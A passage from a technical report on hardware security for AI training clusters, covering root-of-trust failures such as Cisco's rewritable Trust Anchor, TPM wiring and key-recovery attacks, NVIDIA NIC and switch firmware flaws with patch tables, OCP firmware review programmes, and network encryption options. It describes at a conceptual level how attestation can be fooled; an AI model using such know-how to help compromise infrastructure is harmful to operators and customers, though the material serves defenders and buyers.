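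The partition settings are harder to check. A genuine subnet manager with a malicious list of partitions would pass a check of its program. IMA could hash the file that holds the list, but on a cloud fabric the file changes whenever a customer arrives or leaves, so no fixed reference value exists. The operator can calculate the correct hash from its own records after each change. A customer can't do this without seeing which other customers' servers are on the list, so they would need the operator or an auditor to check the hash for them.

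## How have roots of trust and device firmware failed?

Attestation assumes that the root of trust works as designed, that nobody else holds its keys or controls the messages it receives, and that approved firmware is safe to run. Researchers and manufacturers have documented failures of all three assumptions.

| Failure | What a remote verifier sees | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone alters the root of trust | Valid signatures and, if the attacker is careful, the expected measurements, although the device runs other software | A second, intact component that measures the root of trust, or an inspection of the hardware |
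| Someone steals the signing key, or changes messages on their way to the root of trust | The same | An inspection of the hardware or, for a stolen key, signs that another device is using it |
| Genuine firmware contains an exploitable flaw | Valid signatures and accurate measurements of approved firmware | A list of vulnerable releases, once somebody has found and published the flaw |

In the toy example of a measured boot, a switch with the approved boot loader and kernel reports 543. After either of the first two failures, a switch with an altered kernel can also report 543. After the third, 543 is accurate because the switch started the approved software and the attacker took control of it later.

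### Cisco's rewritable root of trust

Cisco introduced its Trust Anchor module in 2013 and put it in many of its routers, switches and firewalls. In *Defeating Cisco Trust Anchor* (2019), Kataria, Housley and colleagues examined the module in one router, the ASR 1001-X. They work at Red Balloon Security, an embedded-device security company.

Cisco built this module on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits depend on a configuration file. The router starts like this:

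1. The FPGA loads its configuration from a separate flash memory chip.
2. The main processor fetches its first code from the FPGA, which holds that code as part of its configuration.
3. The FPGA checks the bootloader. If the check fails, it lets the bootloader run for about 100 seconds and then resets the processor.
4. The bootloader checks the operating system's signature and starts it.

Everything after step 1 depends on the FPGA's configuration, but this type of FPGA can't authenticate what it loads. The flash memory also stays writable while the router is running. The operating system included a tool for updating the configuration, but Kataria and colleagues found that neither the tool nor its driver checked where a new configuration came from.

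The chain of trust was therefore circular. The FPGA checked the bootloader and the bootloader checked the operating system, but the operating system could rewrite the FPGA. An intruder who controlled the operating system once could change the root of trust and keep control after a restart. Secure boot is largely meant to prevent this by returning a device to approved software, however badly an intruder has damaged the running system.

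Keeping the FPGA's design secret gave little protection. Working out the full logic from a configuration file was impractical, but Kataria and colleagues only needed to understand how the chip's pins behaved. Chips in this family have 150 to 550 pins and tens of thousands of logic cells.

### What access the attack needed

According to Cisco (2019), an attacker had to meet three conditions:

- privileged administrative access to the device
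- access to the operating system beneath Cisco's command line, through a documented feature or another vulnerability
- an exploit for that particular hardware platform.

Red Balloon also reported a flaw in the web interface of IOS XE, the router's operating system, that let a logged-in remote user run commands as root. Tenable's *Thrangrycat*, named after Red Balloon's nickname for the FPGA flaw, explains that an attacker could reportedly combine the two flaws to bypass secure boot without physical access to the router. Needing administrative access makes the attack harder, but the UNC3886 intruders had that access on Juniper's routers.

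Attackers needed a separate exploit for each platform, which limited the damage. Kataria and colleagues demonstrated the attack on one router, though they considered it feasible on every Trust Anchor module that uses the same FPGA family. Cisco listed many more affected products, including data-centre switches in the Nexus 9200, 9300 and 9500 series. Cisco knew of no malicious use.

### The dispute and the repair

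Tenable reports that Cisco publicly disputed the claim that the flaw (CVE-2019-1649) affected its Trust Anchor. In its advisory, Cisco instead describes an improper check in the code that manages updates to an FPGA, which it calls part of its Secure Boot hardware.

How the fault is described affects what counts as a repair. If the fault is a missing check, Cisco can add one. Kataria and colleagues consider the rewritable root of trust itself a fault, so they expected new vulnerabilities even after the patches and argued that a proper fix needed different hardware. Their argument is stronger for that router because, although a new check can close the known route to the flash memory, the FPGA still can't reject a false configuration that arrives by another route.

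Cisco chose to repair the devices in place. In most cases, the customer had to reprogram the low-level component on site, and a failed attempt could leave the device unusable and require its replacement. There was no workaround. Red Balloon had reported the flaw in November 2018, and both companies published it on 13 May 2019. Some fixes were available early, including one for the ASR 1001-X, but Cisco planned to release the fix for many Nexus switches in August 2019.

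The repair also doesn't help much if an attacker has already altered the FPGA configuration. The altered version that Kataria and colleagues made blocks later updates to the flash memory. Owners who suspect an old compromise should inspect or replace the hardware, because they can't rely on the router's own software to report which configuration the FPGA has loaded.

Kataria and colleagues still considered the patches worthwhile, because network equipment can stay in service for ten or twenty years. For new designs, they recommended a root of trust that nobody can change and continuous attestation of every component in the chain.

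### What attestation would have shown

The router did not attest the FPGA's configuration once it was in service, so a verifier would have received no measurement of the part that had changed. Evidence about later stages would have depended on how much else the attacker changed.

If the router had also kept a measured-boot record, a verifier could have noticed an attack that only stopped the FPGA from resetting the processor, because the genuine first code could still have recorded the altered bootloader's hash. But the first code is part of the FPGA's configuration, so an attacker who replaced it could have recorded approved hashes for everything that followed.

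On NVIDIA's GB200 switch tray, an eRoT measures the FPGA's configuration, so a similar change should appear in the tray's evidence. A buyer should still ask NVIDIA whether any software on the tray can rewrite the first code that the eRoT runs.

### Attacks on the TPM and its wiring

A discrete TPM is a separate chip on the circuit board. The processor sends it the hash of each boot stage over a few wires. TPM 2.0 can encrypt and authenticate these messages, but the earliest boot code often doesn't use this feature.

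Someone who opens a switch and attaches equipment to the wires connected to its TPM can read the messages sent over them. This is a serious problem for laptops whose TPM releases a disk-encryption key over such wires. It matters less for attestation, because the hashes aren't secret and the attestation key never leaves the TPM.

Changing the messages is worse. In the toy example, equipment on the wires could replace the altered kernel's hash, 206, with the approved value, 835. The TPM would then sign 543, and the altered kernel could edit the log to match.

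An attacker can get the same result by resetting the TPM while the processor keeps running. On a badly designed board, software can trigger the reset, so the attacker doesn't need to open the case. RFC 9683 requires manufacturers to prevent resets of the TPM alone, but a remote verifier can't confirm that they did.

Kataria and colleagues cite an attack by Han and others that exploited a TPM's improper handling of changes in power state. When a computer goes to sleep, its TPM has to save its registers and restore them afterwards. If this fails, software may be able to set the registers to any values.

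Other attacks recover the keys. Some TPMs generated RSA keys with a structure so regular that an attacker could calculate the private key from the public one. Researchers have also recovered keys by measuring small differences in how long a TPM took to sign. An attacker with a stolen attestation key can sign any measurements on any machine, and a fresh nonce doesn't prevent this.

A guarded data centre stops some of these attacks but not others:

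| Attack | What the attacker needs | Threat to a switch in a guarded data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Reading messages on the wires | The switch, open, with equipment attached | Low, and it doesn't let the attacker forge a quote |
| Changing messages on the wires | The same | Low from outsiders, but open to staff, repairers and anyone in the supply chain |
| Resetting the TPM alone | Physical access or, on some boards, control of the operating system | Depends on the board |
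| Disturbing sleep and waking | Control of the operating system on a machine that sleeps | Low, since switches normally run without a break |
| Recovering a key from weak key generation | The public key and enough computing power | Real for affected chips, because guards don't help |
| Recovering a key from signing times | Many timed signatures | Real if an intruder on the switch can request them |

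Owners can deal with the last two by updating the TPM's firmware and replacing its keys. They first need to know which switches are affected, so they should record each switch's TPM model and firmware version.

The table is written from the operator's point of view. A customer or inspector who suspects the operator would need tamper-evident seals or the right to open some of the switches. Wiring attacks are harder on some network cards than on switches. In a BlueField-3, for example, the security controller that signs the measurements is part of the main chip, so an attacker has no board-level wires between them to tap.

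### Exploitable flaws in genuine NIC firmware

In the third kind of failure, the manufacturer releases firmware with a flaw, the card measures that firmware correctly, and an attacker exploits the flaw while the card is running. The attacker doesn't need to tamper with hardware or signatures.

CVE-2025-23350 and CVE-2025-23351 are flaws of this kind in NVIDIA's ConnectX and BlueField cards. Both involve virtual functions, which let one network card appear as several so each virtual machine on a server can have its own. According to NVIDIA's entries, a local user with access to a virtual function could send crafted input to the card's command interface, cause a write outside the intended memory, and run code on the card. Both have a severity score of 9.0 out of 10.

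An attacker who did this could break the card's separation between customers. They might also read the training traffic of everyone who shares the card.

On 22 October 2025, NVIDIA had disclosed another code-execution flaw, CVE-2025-23299, in the management interface. An attacker needs high privileges to exploit it. On an ordinary company server, only trusted administrators have those, but Oracle's InfiniBand customers have root access. If root access is enough to exploit the flaw, a customer could run code on the card and perhaps remove the firmware's block on subnet management packets. The neighbouring switch would still check P_Keys.

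The table gives the first unaffected releases for BlueField cards. The two firmware columns come from NVIDIA's vulnerability entries, reproduced in Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-23350* (2026) and by GCVE (2025). For CVE-2025-23350, the same version limits apply to ConnectX cards. The last column covers a flaw in a separate software component, discussed below.

| Release line | CVE-2025-23299 (firmware) | CVE-2025-23350 (firmware) | CVE-2026-65094 (Virtio-Net) |
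|---|---|---|---|
| General release | 46.1006 | 46.3008 | 25.10.6 |
| Long-term support, 2025 | None listed | None listed | 25.10.2 |
| Long-term support, 2024 | 43.3608 | 43.8002 | 24.10.50 |
| Long-term support, 2023 | 39.5050 | 39.8002 | 23.10.23 |
| Long-term support, 2022 | 35.4554 | 35.8002 | None listed |

Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-23351* (2026) gives the same limit as CVE-2025-23350 for BlueField's general release.

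To use the firmware columns, a verifier has to identify the release line first and then apply that line's minimum version. One minimum for all lines wouldn't work, because release 39.8002 fixes CVE-2025-23350 while 43.3608, despite its higher number, is still vulnerable. A security version number could be simpler to check, but only if NVIDIA raised it when fixing these flaws, and the vulnerability entries don't show whether NVIDIA did.

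### Nine months between a release and its explanation

NVIDIA published CVE-2025-23350 and CVE-2025-23351 on 1 July 2026, but its release notes for BlueField-3 firmware 32.39.8002 are dated 18 September 2025 (NVIDIA, 2025). The 32 identifies the card, so this is release 39.8002, the first in its line without the flaw. If the entry is right, the fixed firmware was available more than nine months before NVIDIA publicly disclosed the flaw.

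Manufacturers often hold back the details of a flaw so that customers can update before attackers know what to look for. The delay helps customers who install every release promptly. But if an operator removed old firmware from the approved list only after NVIDIA announced a flaw, all of its vulnerable cards would have passed attestation throughout those nine months.

Operators can reduce this risk by setting an age limit for firmware, whether or not anyone has reported a flaw in it. For instance, they might stop accepting a long-term support release 60 days after its successor comes out. They would then have to update more often, and each update takes cards out of service and may introduce new faults.

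### A flaw in software that the card doesn't measure

CVE-2026-65094, which also scores 9.0, affects Virtio-Net, the BlueField-3 component that presents the DPU to virtual machines as a standard virtual network card. According to Cyber Security News' *NVIDIA BlueField Vulnerability Enables Code Execution Attacks*, a low-privileged user of a virtual machine could send Virtio-Net a crafted message, write chosen data to a chosen memory location, and then run code. NVIDIA found the flaw itself, and the article mentions no known exploitation.

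NVIDIA released the patches on 28 July 2026, according to AhnLab's *Security Update Advisory for NVIDIA (Networking Bluefield ConnectX) Products* (2026). AhnLab's list of patched versions matches the table above, but its list of affected products has 1.7.21 where 23.10.23 presumably belongs. NVIDIA's bulletin is therefore the safer source for owners of the oldest supported line.

This flaw is harder for a verifier to deal with than the firmware flaws. NVIDIA gives Virtio-Net its own version numbers and distributes it through its DPU software channels, which suggests that it is separate from the NIC firmware. The BlueField-3's signed report doesn't cover services on the DPU's Linux system, so cards with vulnerable and repaired versions of Virtio-Net could produce the same firmware hashes.

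The operator would have to get the version number from the DPU's own software. That is enough to find cards somebody forgot to update, but not to rule out an intruder.

### Flaws in switch operating systems

In February 2026, NVIDIA disclosed a similar flaw, CVE-2025-33180, in the management interface of its switch software, Cumulus Linux and NVOS. A user with few privileges could inject a command and gain more privileges, according to *CVE-2025-33180* (2026), an entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute.

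On 18 August, NVIDIA released patches for three more, which AhnLab's *NVIDIA (Triton Inference Server) Product Security Update Recommendation for August 2026* (2026) lists:

| Flaw | Affected software | Result | Fixed releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-24183 | Cumulus Linux | A local user could gain more privileges | 5.16, 5.11.5 and 5.9.5 |
| CVE-2026-24184 | Cumulus Linux | A neighbouring device could run code on the switch | 5.16, 5.11.5 and 5.9.5 |
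| CVE-2026-24185 | NVOS | Someone could gain more privileges through a configuration error in remote login | 25.0.2.4438 for GB300 systems and 25.0.2.6077 for XDR InfiniBand switches |

The second flaw is the most worrying for a training cluster. It involves LLDP, a protocol that devices at either end of a cable use to announce themselves to each other. According to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24184* (2026), the attacker needs no password, only a connection to an adjacent network. A server's neighbour is its leaf switch, so a customer with root access to a server might have been able to attack the switch, which also serves other customers. NVIDIA rates the attack as complex, and turning off LLDP on ports that face customers should prevent it.

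A boot quote would not reveal this attack, because it targets a running program. Cumulus Linux also has no documented quote, so a remote party couldn't get signed evidence of whether the switch runs 5.16 or an older release.

NVOS provides quotes, but they might not distinguish a repaired switch from a vulnerable one. With IMA off, the quotes cover the boot process only up to the kernel, and NVIDIA could fix a configuration error in remote login without changing anything they cover. An owner can check by installing the vulnerable and repaired releases in turn on a spare switch and comparing the PCR 4 values.

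### Does attestation help by finding unpatched devices?

Defenders of attestation can reply that most attackers use known flaws, which an operator can remove quickly if it knows which release each device runs. A large cluster has thousands of cards, and some will miss an update because a server was under repair or an installation failed. Signed reports let the operator find these cards even if its inventory is wrong. They also let a customer check a provider's claim that every card is up to date.

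The reply is sound for NIC firmware, because a verifier can use NVIDIA's reference files to identify the release on a ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8 or BlueField-3, and the operator can check that release against the list of known flaws.

Owners who find a vulnerable card can't always repair it, because many operators get their firmware from the server's manufacturer. Dell first published its fix for CVE-2025-23299 on 3 March 2026, in *DSA-2026-121* (2026), 132 days after NVIDIA disclosed the flaw. Until then, a verifier would have had to either reject every affected Dell card or let a known flaw into the cluster.

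As a third choice, operators can admit such a card with restrictions. For the flaws that depend on virtual functions, they could use the card only in servers that run one customer's work, and give no virtual functions to outsiders. The scheduling software would then need a result from the verifier that specifies which jobs a server may take, not just whether it passed.

Dell's March releases also show how soon a list of approved firmware goes out of date. Dell supplied version 28.46.3048 for the ConnectX-7, which, judging by its number, is late enough to include the fix for CVE-2025-23350. It supplied 20.43.3608 for one version of the older ConnectX-6, which is below that flaw's cutoff of 43.8002. Both cards were up to date in March, but by July only the ConnectX-7 was. Dell doesn't supply these updates for BlueField-2 or BlueField-3 cards and refers their owners to NVIDIA.

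Attestation is less useful for deciding whether an attacker has already exploited a flaw. If an intruder runs code on a card in June and the operator updates it in July, later reports show the approved release and no trace of the gradients the intruder copied or the management keys they stole. If a vulnerable card served untrusted users, then as well as updating the card, the operator should at least replace any keys it could read and compare its saved settings with the values from installation.

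The benefit also depends on someone having found the flaw. Independent reviewers may find some flaws before release, but a verifier that has only hashes and version numbers cannot find any.

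## What does an independent firmware review add?

Attestation identifies the firmware on a device, and an independent review looks for flaws in that firmware. Attestation can confirm that a card runs a particular release even if no outsider has examined that release, and even a thorough review can't show which cards run it.

A review of Caliptra found a flaw that a hash comparison would probably have missed. Caliptra is an open-source root of trust for building into other chips, founded by AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA. The security company NCC Group (2023) found 26 vulnerabilities in it, including a high-risk flaw in the read-only code that verifies firmware. A malicious surrounding chip could interfere with the circuit that calculates SHA-512 hashes, so that Caliptra verified a clean image but ran a malicious one. A measurement taken from the clean image would have matched its reference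 value. Caliptra's developers addressed the findings before NCC Group published them.

NCC Group did this work under S.A.F.E., a programme that the Open Compute Project launched in 2023. Many data-centre operators were already commissioning their own audits, but the project noted at the launch that often only certain customers saw the results, and that a single audit at the time of purchase missed any flaws that later updates introduced. Under S.A.F.E., many buyers can use one review, and manufacturers are expected to have each new release reviewed.

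### From threat model to published report

A review of a NIC manufacturer's new firmware starts with a threat model, which lists what the firmware has to protect, who might attack it and through which interfaces. One objective might be to stop anyone from reinstalling old firmware. Under the Open Compute Project's *Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement* (2023), the reviewer checks the manufacturer's threat model for gaps, or writes one if the manufacturer has none.

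The manufacturer chooses a reviewer from an approved list, and the two agree on the scope. The manufacturer then hands over its design documents, circuit diagrams and source code, and makes its engineers available for questions. Reviewers mostly read code by hand, and for some scopes they also test the hardware.

*OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025) describes the remaining steps from a reviewer's side. The reviewer gives the manufacturer a detailed confidential report, the manufacturer fixes the problems it chooses to, and the reviewer tests the fixes and updates the report. If the manufacturer asks for publication, the reviewer also produces a short-form report. This is a signed, machine-readable file that identifies the manufacturer, device and firmware version, summarises the review's scope, and lists each vulnerability with a severity score and a brief description.

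For the next firmware release, the manufacturer gives the reviewer the changes to the code and design. The reviewer concentrates on those and checks whether they change the threat model.

### The three scopes

The scopes build on each other, as Tetrel's *Open Compute Project* explains. The questions in the last column are illustrations.

| Scope | Attacks that the reviewer considers | A question about a NIC or DPU |
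|---|---|---|
| 1 | Attacks through interfaces that reach outside the chip, such as the connection to the server, debug ports and external flash memory | Can a customer's virtual machine send a command that overwrites the card's memory? |
| 2 | Also attacks by one part of the device on another | Can altered Arm software make the security controller sign a false measurement? |
| 3 | Also physical attacks on the chip | Can someone disturb the chip's power supply so that it skips a signature check? |

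In a scope 1 review, the reviewer looks for passwords or keys left in the code, memory errors, forgotten debug functions and ways around secure boot. The reviewer also describes how the firmware implements DICE and SPDM. This description matters to anyone who relies on attestation, because a mistake in that code could make the device's evidence unreliable.

Kondziela and colleagues give examples from the other two scopes. In one device, they found unclear boundaries between the main system and a newly developed protected environment, which would have let one exploit the other. In another, they tried to bypass secure boot by injecting faults into the main chip, and quickly showed that such attacks were plausible. For scope 3, IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Cybersecurity Services* (2026) also recommends reviewing the chip's design code to check for the necessary protections.

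Different parts of a device can be reviewed at different scopes. The Open Compute Project gives the example of a processor with a scope 3 review for its root of trust and a scope 2 review for its application cores. A customer who suspects the operator of tampering with hardware would want a scope 3 review for the part of a NIC that holds its keys.

### Why nobody passes or fails

The Open Compute Project chose not to write exact criteria like those in Common Criteria and FIPS, two established security certifications. Reviewers report what they find, and Keysight, which sells these reviews, tells customers to expect findings in every one. The buyer decides whether the remaining flaws are acceptable. For instance, a flaw in a NIC's virtual functions could be serious for a cloud provider but harmless to an operator who has turned them off.

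The Open Compute Project is less careful in its marketing of the programme. In *The OCP Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (S.A.F.E.) Program*, it promises an "approved product" listing and a logo once the reviewer submits a report. A NIC could carry that logo and still have a serious unfixed flaw, so the buyer has to read the report. The logo rules out some very superficial reviews, because a reviewer can refuse to issue a short-form report if the manufacturer supplies too little information.

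### Which devices have published reports?

Short-form reports go into the Open Compute Project's public repository, *OCP-Security-SAFE* (2023), in folders arranged by manufacturer, year and product. We found no report for a NIC, DPU or switch. The table lists only the reports that reviewers and Open Compute Project members mention publicly, so the repository may contain others.

| Device class | Manufacturer and product | Firmware | Reviewer | Date | Unfixed findings |
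|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIC | None found | – | – | – | – |
| DPU | None found | – | – | – | – |
| Switch | None found | – | – | – | – |
| Storage drive | SK hynix PE9x10 | 4109CA30 | IOActive | 2023 | Unknown |
| GPU | AMD MI300X | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Root of trust | Caliptra | Read-only code, first replaceable code and runtime firmware | NCC Group | October 2023 | Developers addressed all 26 findings before publication |

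IOActive describes its SK hynix report as covering threat modelling, so the title alone doesn't show how much code the reviewers read. The AMD entry comes from Microsoft, which helped create the programme.

A buyer of network equipment should look in the manufacturer's folder for a review of the exact product and release. If there isn't one, the manufacturer may have commissioned a review and kept it private, so it is worth asking.

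### Matching a review to a device

To use a review in attestation, a verifier has to show that the firmware on a device is the firmware the reviewer examined. The simplest way would be to match the hash in the short-form report to the one in the device's signed measurements. Microsoft mentions a demonstration by Intel that combined reviews with attestation.

A reviewer's hash of the complete release file is unlikely to match any measurement from NVIDIA's BlueField-3 or ConnectX-7, even if the reviewer and the card both use SHA-512, because these cards hash each part of their firmware separately. NVIDIA lists the separate measurements as supported on the ConnectX-7 from firmware 28.38 onwards.

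Take the BlueField-3 from the earlier comparison, whose three firmware hashes were a41c, 58e0 and 0d97. Suppose a reviewer has published the hash 9f30 for the release file. The verifier could connect them like this:

1. Check the reviewer's signature on the short-form report. The repository keeps the public key beside the report, so the verifier should confirm the key with the reviewer directly.
2. Download the release file from NVIDIA, hash it with the reviewer's algorithm and confirm that the result is 9f30.
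3. Find out which hashes a card should report when it runs that file.
4. Send a card a fresh nonce and compare its signed measurements with those hashes.

Step 3 is the difficult one. The verifier could take the three values from NVIDIA's CoRIM for the release, but it would have to trust NVIDIA that the reviewed file produces those measurements. It could instead install the file on a spare card and save the measurements the card reports, as long as it trusts that card's hardware.

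If the reviewer put the three attested hashes in the signed report, other verifiers could skip steps 2 and 3. The Open Compute Project added "manifest support" to its framework in October 2024, which may allow a report to list several hashes, but the revision history doesn't explain the term.

Version numbers are a weaker substitute. The ConnectX-8 reports its firmware versions, and a verifier could compare them with the version in a short-form report. But a manufacturer could give two builds the same number, for example when it makes a special build for one customer.

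Without a published report for a NIC, DPU or switch, nobody can use public evidence to test whether the hashes would be comparable on a real network device.

Even a perfect hash match does not prove that the firmware was built from the source code the reviewers read, because the hash identifies only the compiled file. IOActive includes the build environment in a scope 1 review, which gives some assurance that it was. A reproducible build would let the reviewer confirm it.

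### What S.O.L.I.D. adds

S.A.F.E. doesn't set a minimum level of security. The Open Compute Project set one in January 2026 with S.O.L.I.D. (Securing Of Latest Infrastructure Devices), a list of requirements (Hummel, 2026, *Requirements*). The table gives the requirements most relevant to network devices.

| Subject | Requirement | Why it matters here |
|---|---|---|
| Review | An approved reviewer examines the design and source code, and the short-form report is public | Buyers could count on seeing a report |
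| Measurements | They include everything that affects security, such as settings and debug modes, and the device repeats them when it reloads firmware | Code loaded during a partial restart would show up |
| Protocol | SPDM 1.5 or later, with signatures that should withstand quantum computers | NVIDIA documents SPDM 1.1 and P-384 signatures, which don't meet this |
| Old firmware | The device won't run an older release written over a newer one | An intruder couldn't bring back a flaw that way |
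| Writing to firmware | Nobody can change firmware after startup finishes | Cisco's router let its running operating system rewrite its root of trust |
| Known flaws | The manufacturer tells customers about them on an agreed timetable | Operators could stop accepting vulnerable releases sooner |

Hummel also prefers, but doesn't require, a public log of signed firmware and a way for the customer to sign firmware alongside the manufacturer.

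The rules vary by device. According to *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, a Semiconductor Engineering article that promotes Keysight's reviews, switches and routers have to meet extra requirements for memory, roots of trust, whole platforms and networking. Of these, NICs have to meet only the networking requirements. The rule that a root of trust must resist fault injection therefore applies to switches but apparently not to NICs, although a NIC also holds secret keys. The article doesn't list DPUs as a category, so a buyer would have to agree with the manufacturer on which rules apply.

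According to Tetrel, manufacturers declare for themselves that they meet S.O.L.I.D., and reviewers check the declarations during a S.A.F.E. review. If a device misses a requirement, the reviewer records whether the device is still secure and why. Hummel likewise accepts products with vulnerabilities, depending on how the buyer will use the products. S.O.L.I.D. gives buyers a common list of requirements to write into their contracts, but they still have to judge each exception.

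### Limits of the programme

The manufacturer hires the reviewer and negotiates the scope, so a reviewer who wants more work has a reason to be lenient. To counter this, the Open Compute Project has a technical committee approve reviewers, mainly on the quality of their sample reports. New reviewers serve a one-year probation, later approvals last one to three years, and the committee can withdraw approval at any time. A company can't control the firm that reviews its products, and reviewers can't be affiliated with a firm that sells vulnerabilities.

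These rules should exclude incompetent reviewers, but overly narrow scopes are harder to prevent. The Open Compute Project publishes the scope, so buyers can at least see what the manufacturer left out. A large customer can also request a review and press for a wider scope.

The manufacturer also controls publication. Kondziela and colleagues publish only at its explicit request, and Atredis Partners, another reviewer, waits for its final authorisation. A manufacturer that dislikes the results can therefore keep them private, and outsiders can't tell that a review took place. Under the programme's rules, a manufacturer can't claim endorsement for a product without publishing the report, but this works only if buyers insist on endorsement.

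Reviews also go out of date. The framework requires one for every production version. Reviewing only the changes makes this more practical, but it may miss an old flaw that the first reviewer overlooked. Reports may also arrive late. Suppose each report comes out 70 days after the firmware release, and an operator stops accepting a release 60 days after its successor appears. The operator would then have no reviewed release on its approved list for 10 days. It would have to accept unreviewed firmware for that time or keep the old release longer, perhaps with a flaw that the new one fixes.

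The confidential report contains most of what an outside expert would want, including the analysis behind each finding and the areas the reviewer couldn't fully test. The Open Compute Project accepts this secrecy because manufacturers might otherwise refuse to share their source code. NCC Group's Caliptra report was published in full, but Caliptra's code was already open.

The short-form report can also be temporarily incomplete. If a flaw will take a long time to fix, the manufacturer may leave it out or delay the whole report, typically for up to 90 days. A new report with no findings could therefore omit a serious flaw that the manufacturer and reviewer both know about. An operator can ask the manufacturer whether it has withheld any findings, and check the repository again after 90 days.

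## Can encryption remove the need to trust the switches?

Encryption can keep training data secret from the switches that carry it, so an operator doesn't have to attest them for that purpose. The sender encrypts each packet and adds an authentication tag, a short value that only someone with the key can calculate. A switch without the key can delay or drop the packet but can't read it, and the receiver will detect any change to the packet.

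Ordinary RDMA has no such protection. Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues point out that an attacker on the path can read and change its packets. If the packets carry program code to be written into another server's memory, the attacker can change them to run their own code there.

Encryption takes the switches out of the TCB only under these conditions:

- No switch holds a key, and encryption starts and ends in devices that the owner trusts.
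- The receiver rejects repeated packets as well as altered ones.
- No switch needs to read the data to do its job.
- The hardware can encrypt fast enough for training.
- Only the right devices receive the keys.

### Encrypting one packet

Most of the protocols below use AES-GCM, a method that encrypts data and authenticates it. The sender turns the key and a nonce into a stream of random-looking bits, called the keystream, and combines it with the data:

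`ciphertext = data XOR keystream(key, nonce)`

`tag = T(key, nonce, headers, ciphertext)`

XOR gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match, and T is the function that calculates the tag. The nonce here can be a simple counter that everyone can see, unlike the random nonce in attestation, but it must never repeat under the same key.

Suppose the keystream is 1010 and the data is 0110, which gives the ciphertext 1100. If the sender reuses the nonce for the data 0011, the keystream is the same and the ciphertext is 1001. An attacker who XORs the two ciphertexts gets 0101, which is also the XOR of the two pieces of data. Anyone who knows one piece can then work out the other. Repeating a nonce in AES-GCM can also let an attacker forge tags.

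RDMA already numbers its packets, but the number has only 24 bits. According to slides from the OpenFabrics Alliance, a ConnectX-5 card can send 200 million packets per second, so it would run through all 16.8 million numbers in about 80 milliseconds. sRDMA, the encrypted version of RDMA that Taranov and colleagues propose, keeps a 64-bit counter at each end and sends only the lowest 24 bits. The receiver can work out the rest because packets arrive roughly in order. At the same speed, a 64-bit counter would take about 2,900 years to run out.

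The counter also prevents replay. Without it, a switch could save an encrypted packet of gradients and send it again after the receiver had reused the buffer. The tag would still be valid, so the old gradients would overwrite new ones.

### MACsec: decryption at every switch

MACsec encrypts Ethernet traffic separately on each cable, as Semiconductor Engineering's *Network Security For AI/HPC* explains. Each switch decrypts each packet, determines where to send it and encrypts it again for the next cable.

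A packet that passes through five switches in Meta's network crosses six cables, so MACsec would encrypt and decrypt it six times, and all five switches would have the plaintext. MACsec therefore protects against someone who taps a cable, for instance between two buildings, but not against a compromised switch.

### IPsec and PSP: decryption at the receiving NIC

IPsec can encrypt a packet in the sending NIC and keep it encrypted until it reaches the receiving NIC, which hides the gradients from the switches in between. According to slides from Netdev, a Linux networking conference, a RoCE v2 packet that writes to memory also carries the memory address and the R_Key that authorises the write. IPsec encrypts both, so a switch can't steal the R_Key.

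Encryption also hides the RDMA connection number, which Meta's switches use to choose a path. If the switches can read only the two NICs' addresses, they may send all the traffic between those NICs along one path and overload it. Wrapping the encrypted packet in a new UDP header helps, because the sender can vary the port number.

Google found another problem with IPsec. Hardware versions of it keep the full encryption state of every connection in a table on the card, and Google said this could not economically support its scale, as quoted in iTnews' *Google open sources data centre scale encryption*. Google designed PSP, the PSP Security Protocol, to avoid that table. Linux kernel documentation's *PSP Security Protocol* describes its main feature, which is that the receiver calculates its keys when it needs them instead of storing them:

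`connection key = F(device key, SPI)`

The device key is a secret inside the receiving NIC, the SPI is a number that identifies the connection, and F is a one-way function. Setting up a connection works roughly like this:

1. The receiving NIC derives a key for a new SPI.
2. The receiving server sends the key and the SPI to the sender over a channel that they have already secured.
3. The sending NIC encrypts packets with that key and puts the SPI in each one, unencrypted.
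4. The receiving NIC reads the SPI and derives the same key again.

A single device key therefore protects all of a card's incoming traffic. An attacker who copied packets at a switch and later extracted that key could decrypt every copied packet sent while the key was in use.

An early draft from Huawei and China Mobile engineers, *Stateless Encryption Profile for Enhanced Encapsulating Security Payload (EESP)* (Xia, Jiang and Yue, 2026), proposes using PSP's approach in IPsec. Endpoints would derive their keys from a small set of root keys and information in each packet.

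### Ultra Ethernet's security layer

The Ultra Ethernet Consortium, which networking and computing companies set up in 2023, published version 1.0 of its specification in June 2025. The specification defines a replacement for RoCE with its own encryption, the Transport Security Sublayer (UET-TSS). According to heise online's *This is what the new standard for Ethernet in AI clusters should*, UET-TSS builds on IPsec and PSP and offers AES-GCM, key derivation and replay protection.

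Encryption can use one key for a whole group of devices, which is more efficient than using a separate key for each pair. A training job with 1,000 NICs has 499,500 possible pairs. With a group key, however, one compromised NIC could expose the traffic of the whole job and perhaps forge packets from other members.

Semiconductor Engineering's *Securing Terabit Ethernet For AI* argues that data centres need MACsec, IPsec and UET-TSS together, because each has a different role. This is reasonable general advice, since MACsec can hide the addresses that the other two leave visible to someone tapping a cable. But only IPsec and UET-TSS help against a compromised switch.

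Rambus sells chip designers a circuit design for UET-TSS that runs at up to 1.6 terabits per second. NVIDIA's documents for the ConnectX-8 don't list UET-TSS, so a card sold for AI clusters may not include it.

### Encryption before the data reaches the NIC

A server can also encrypt its data before handing it to the NIC. One way is to use a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts so that the server's own operating system can't read it. NVIDIA's recent GPUs can extend this protection to their memory. The virtual machine encrypts the gradients in software, so the NIC carries only ciphertext.

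In principle, the GPU could encrypt network traffic itself. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) estimates that AES-256 takes roughly 50 operations per byte on an H100 GPU. At 50 gigabytes per second, the speed of a 400-gigabit network card, that is 2.5 trillion operations per second. A dedicated circuit would avoid this load, because it can prepare the keystream before the data arrives.

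The table compares the trusted computing base (TCB) for the claim "nobody on the path read our gradients". In every row, the TCB also includes the two GPUs and whatever distributes the keys.

| Method | Who holds the traffic keys | Where plaintext appears between the GPUs | Rest of the TCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| No encryption | Nobody | Everywhere | Both servers, both NICs, all cables and switches on the path |
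| MACsec | NICs and switches | Servers, NICs and switches | Both servers, both NICs, all switches on the path |
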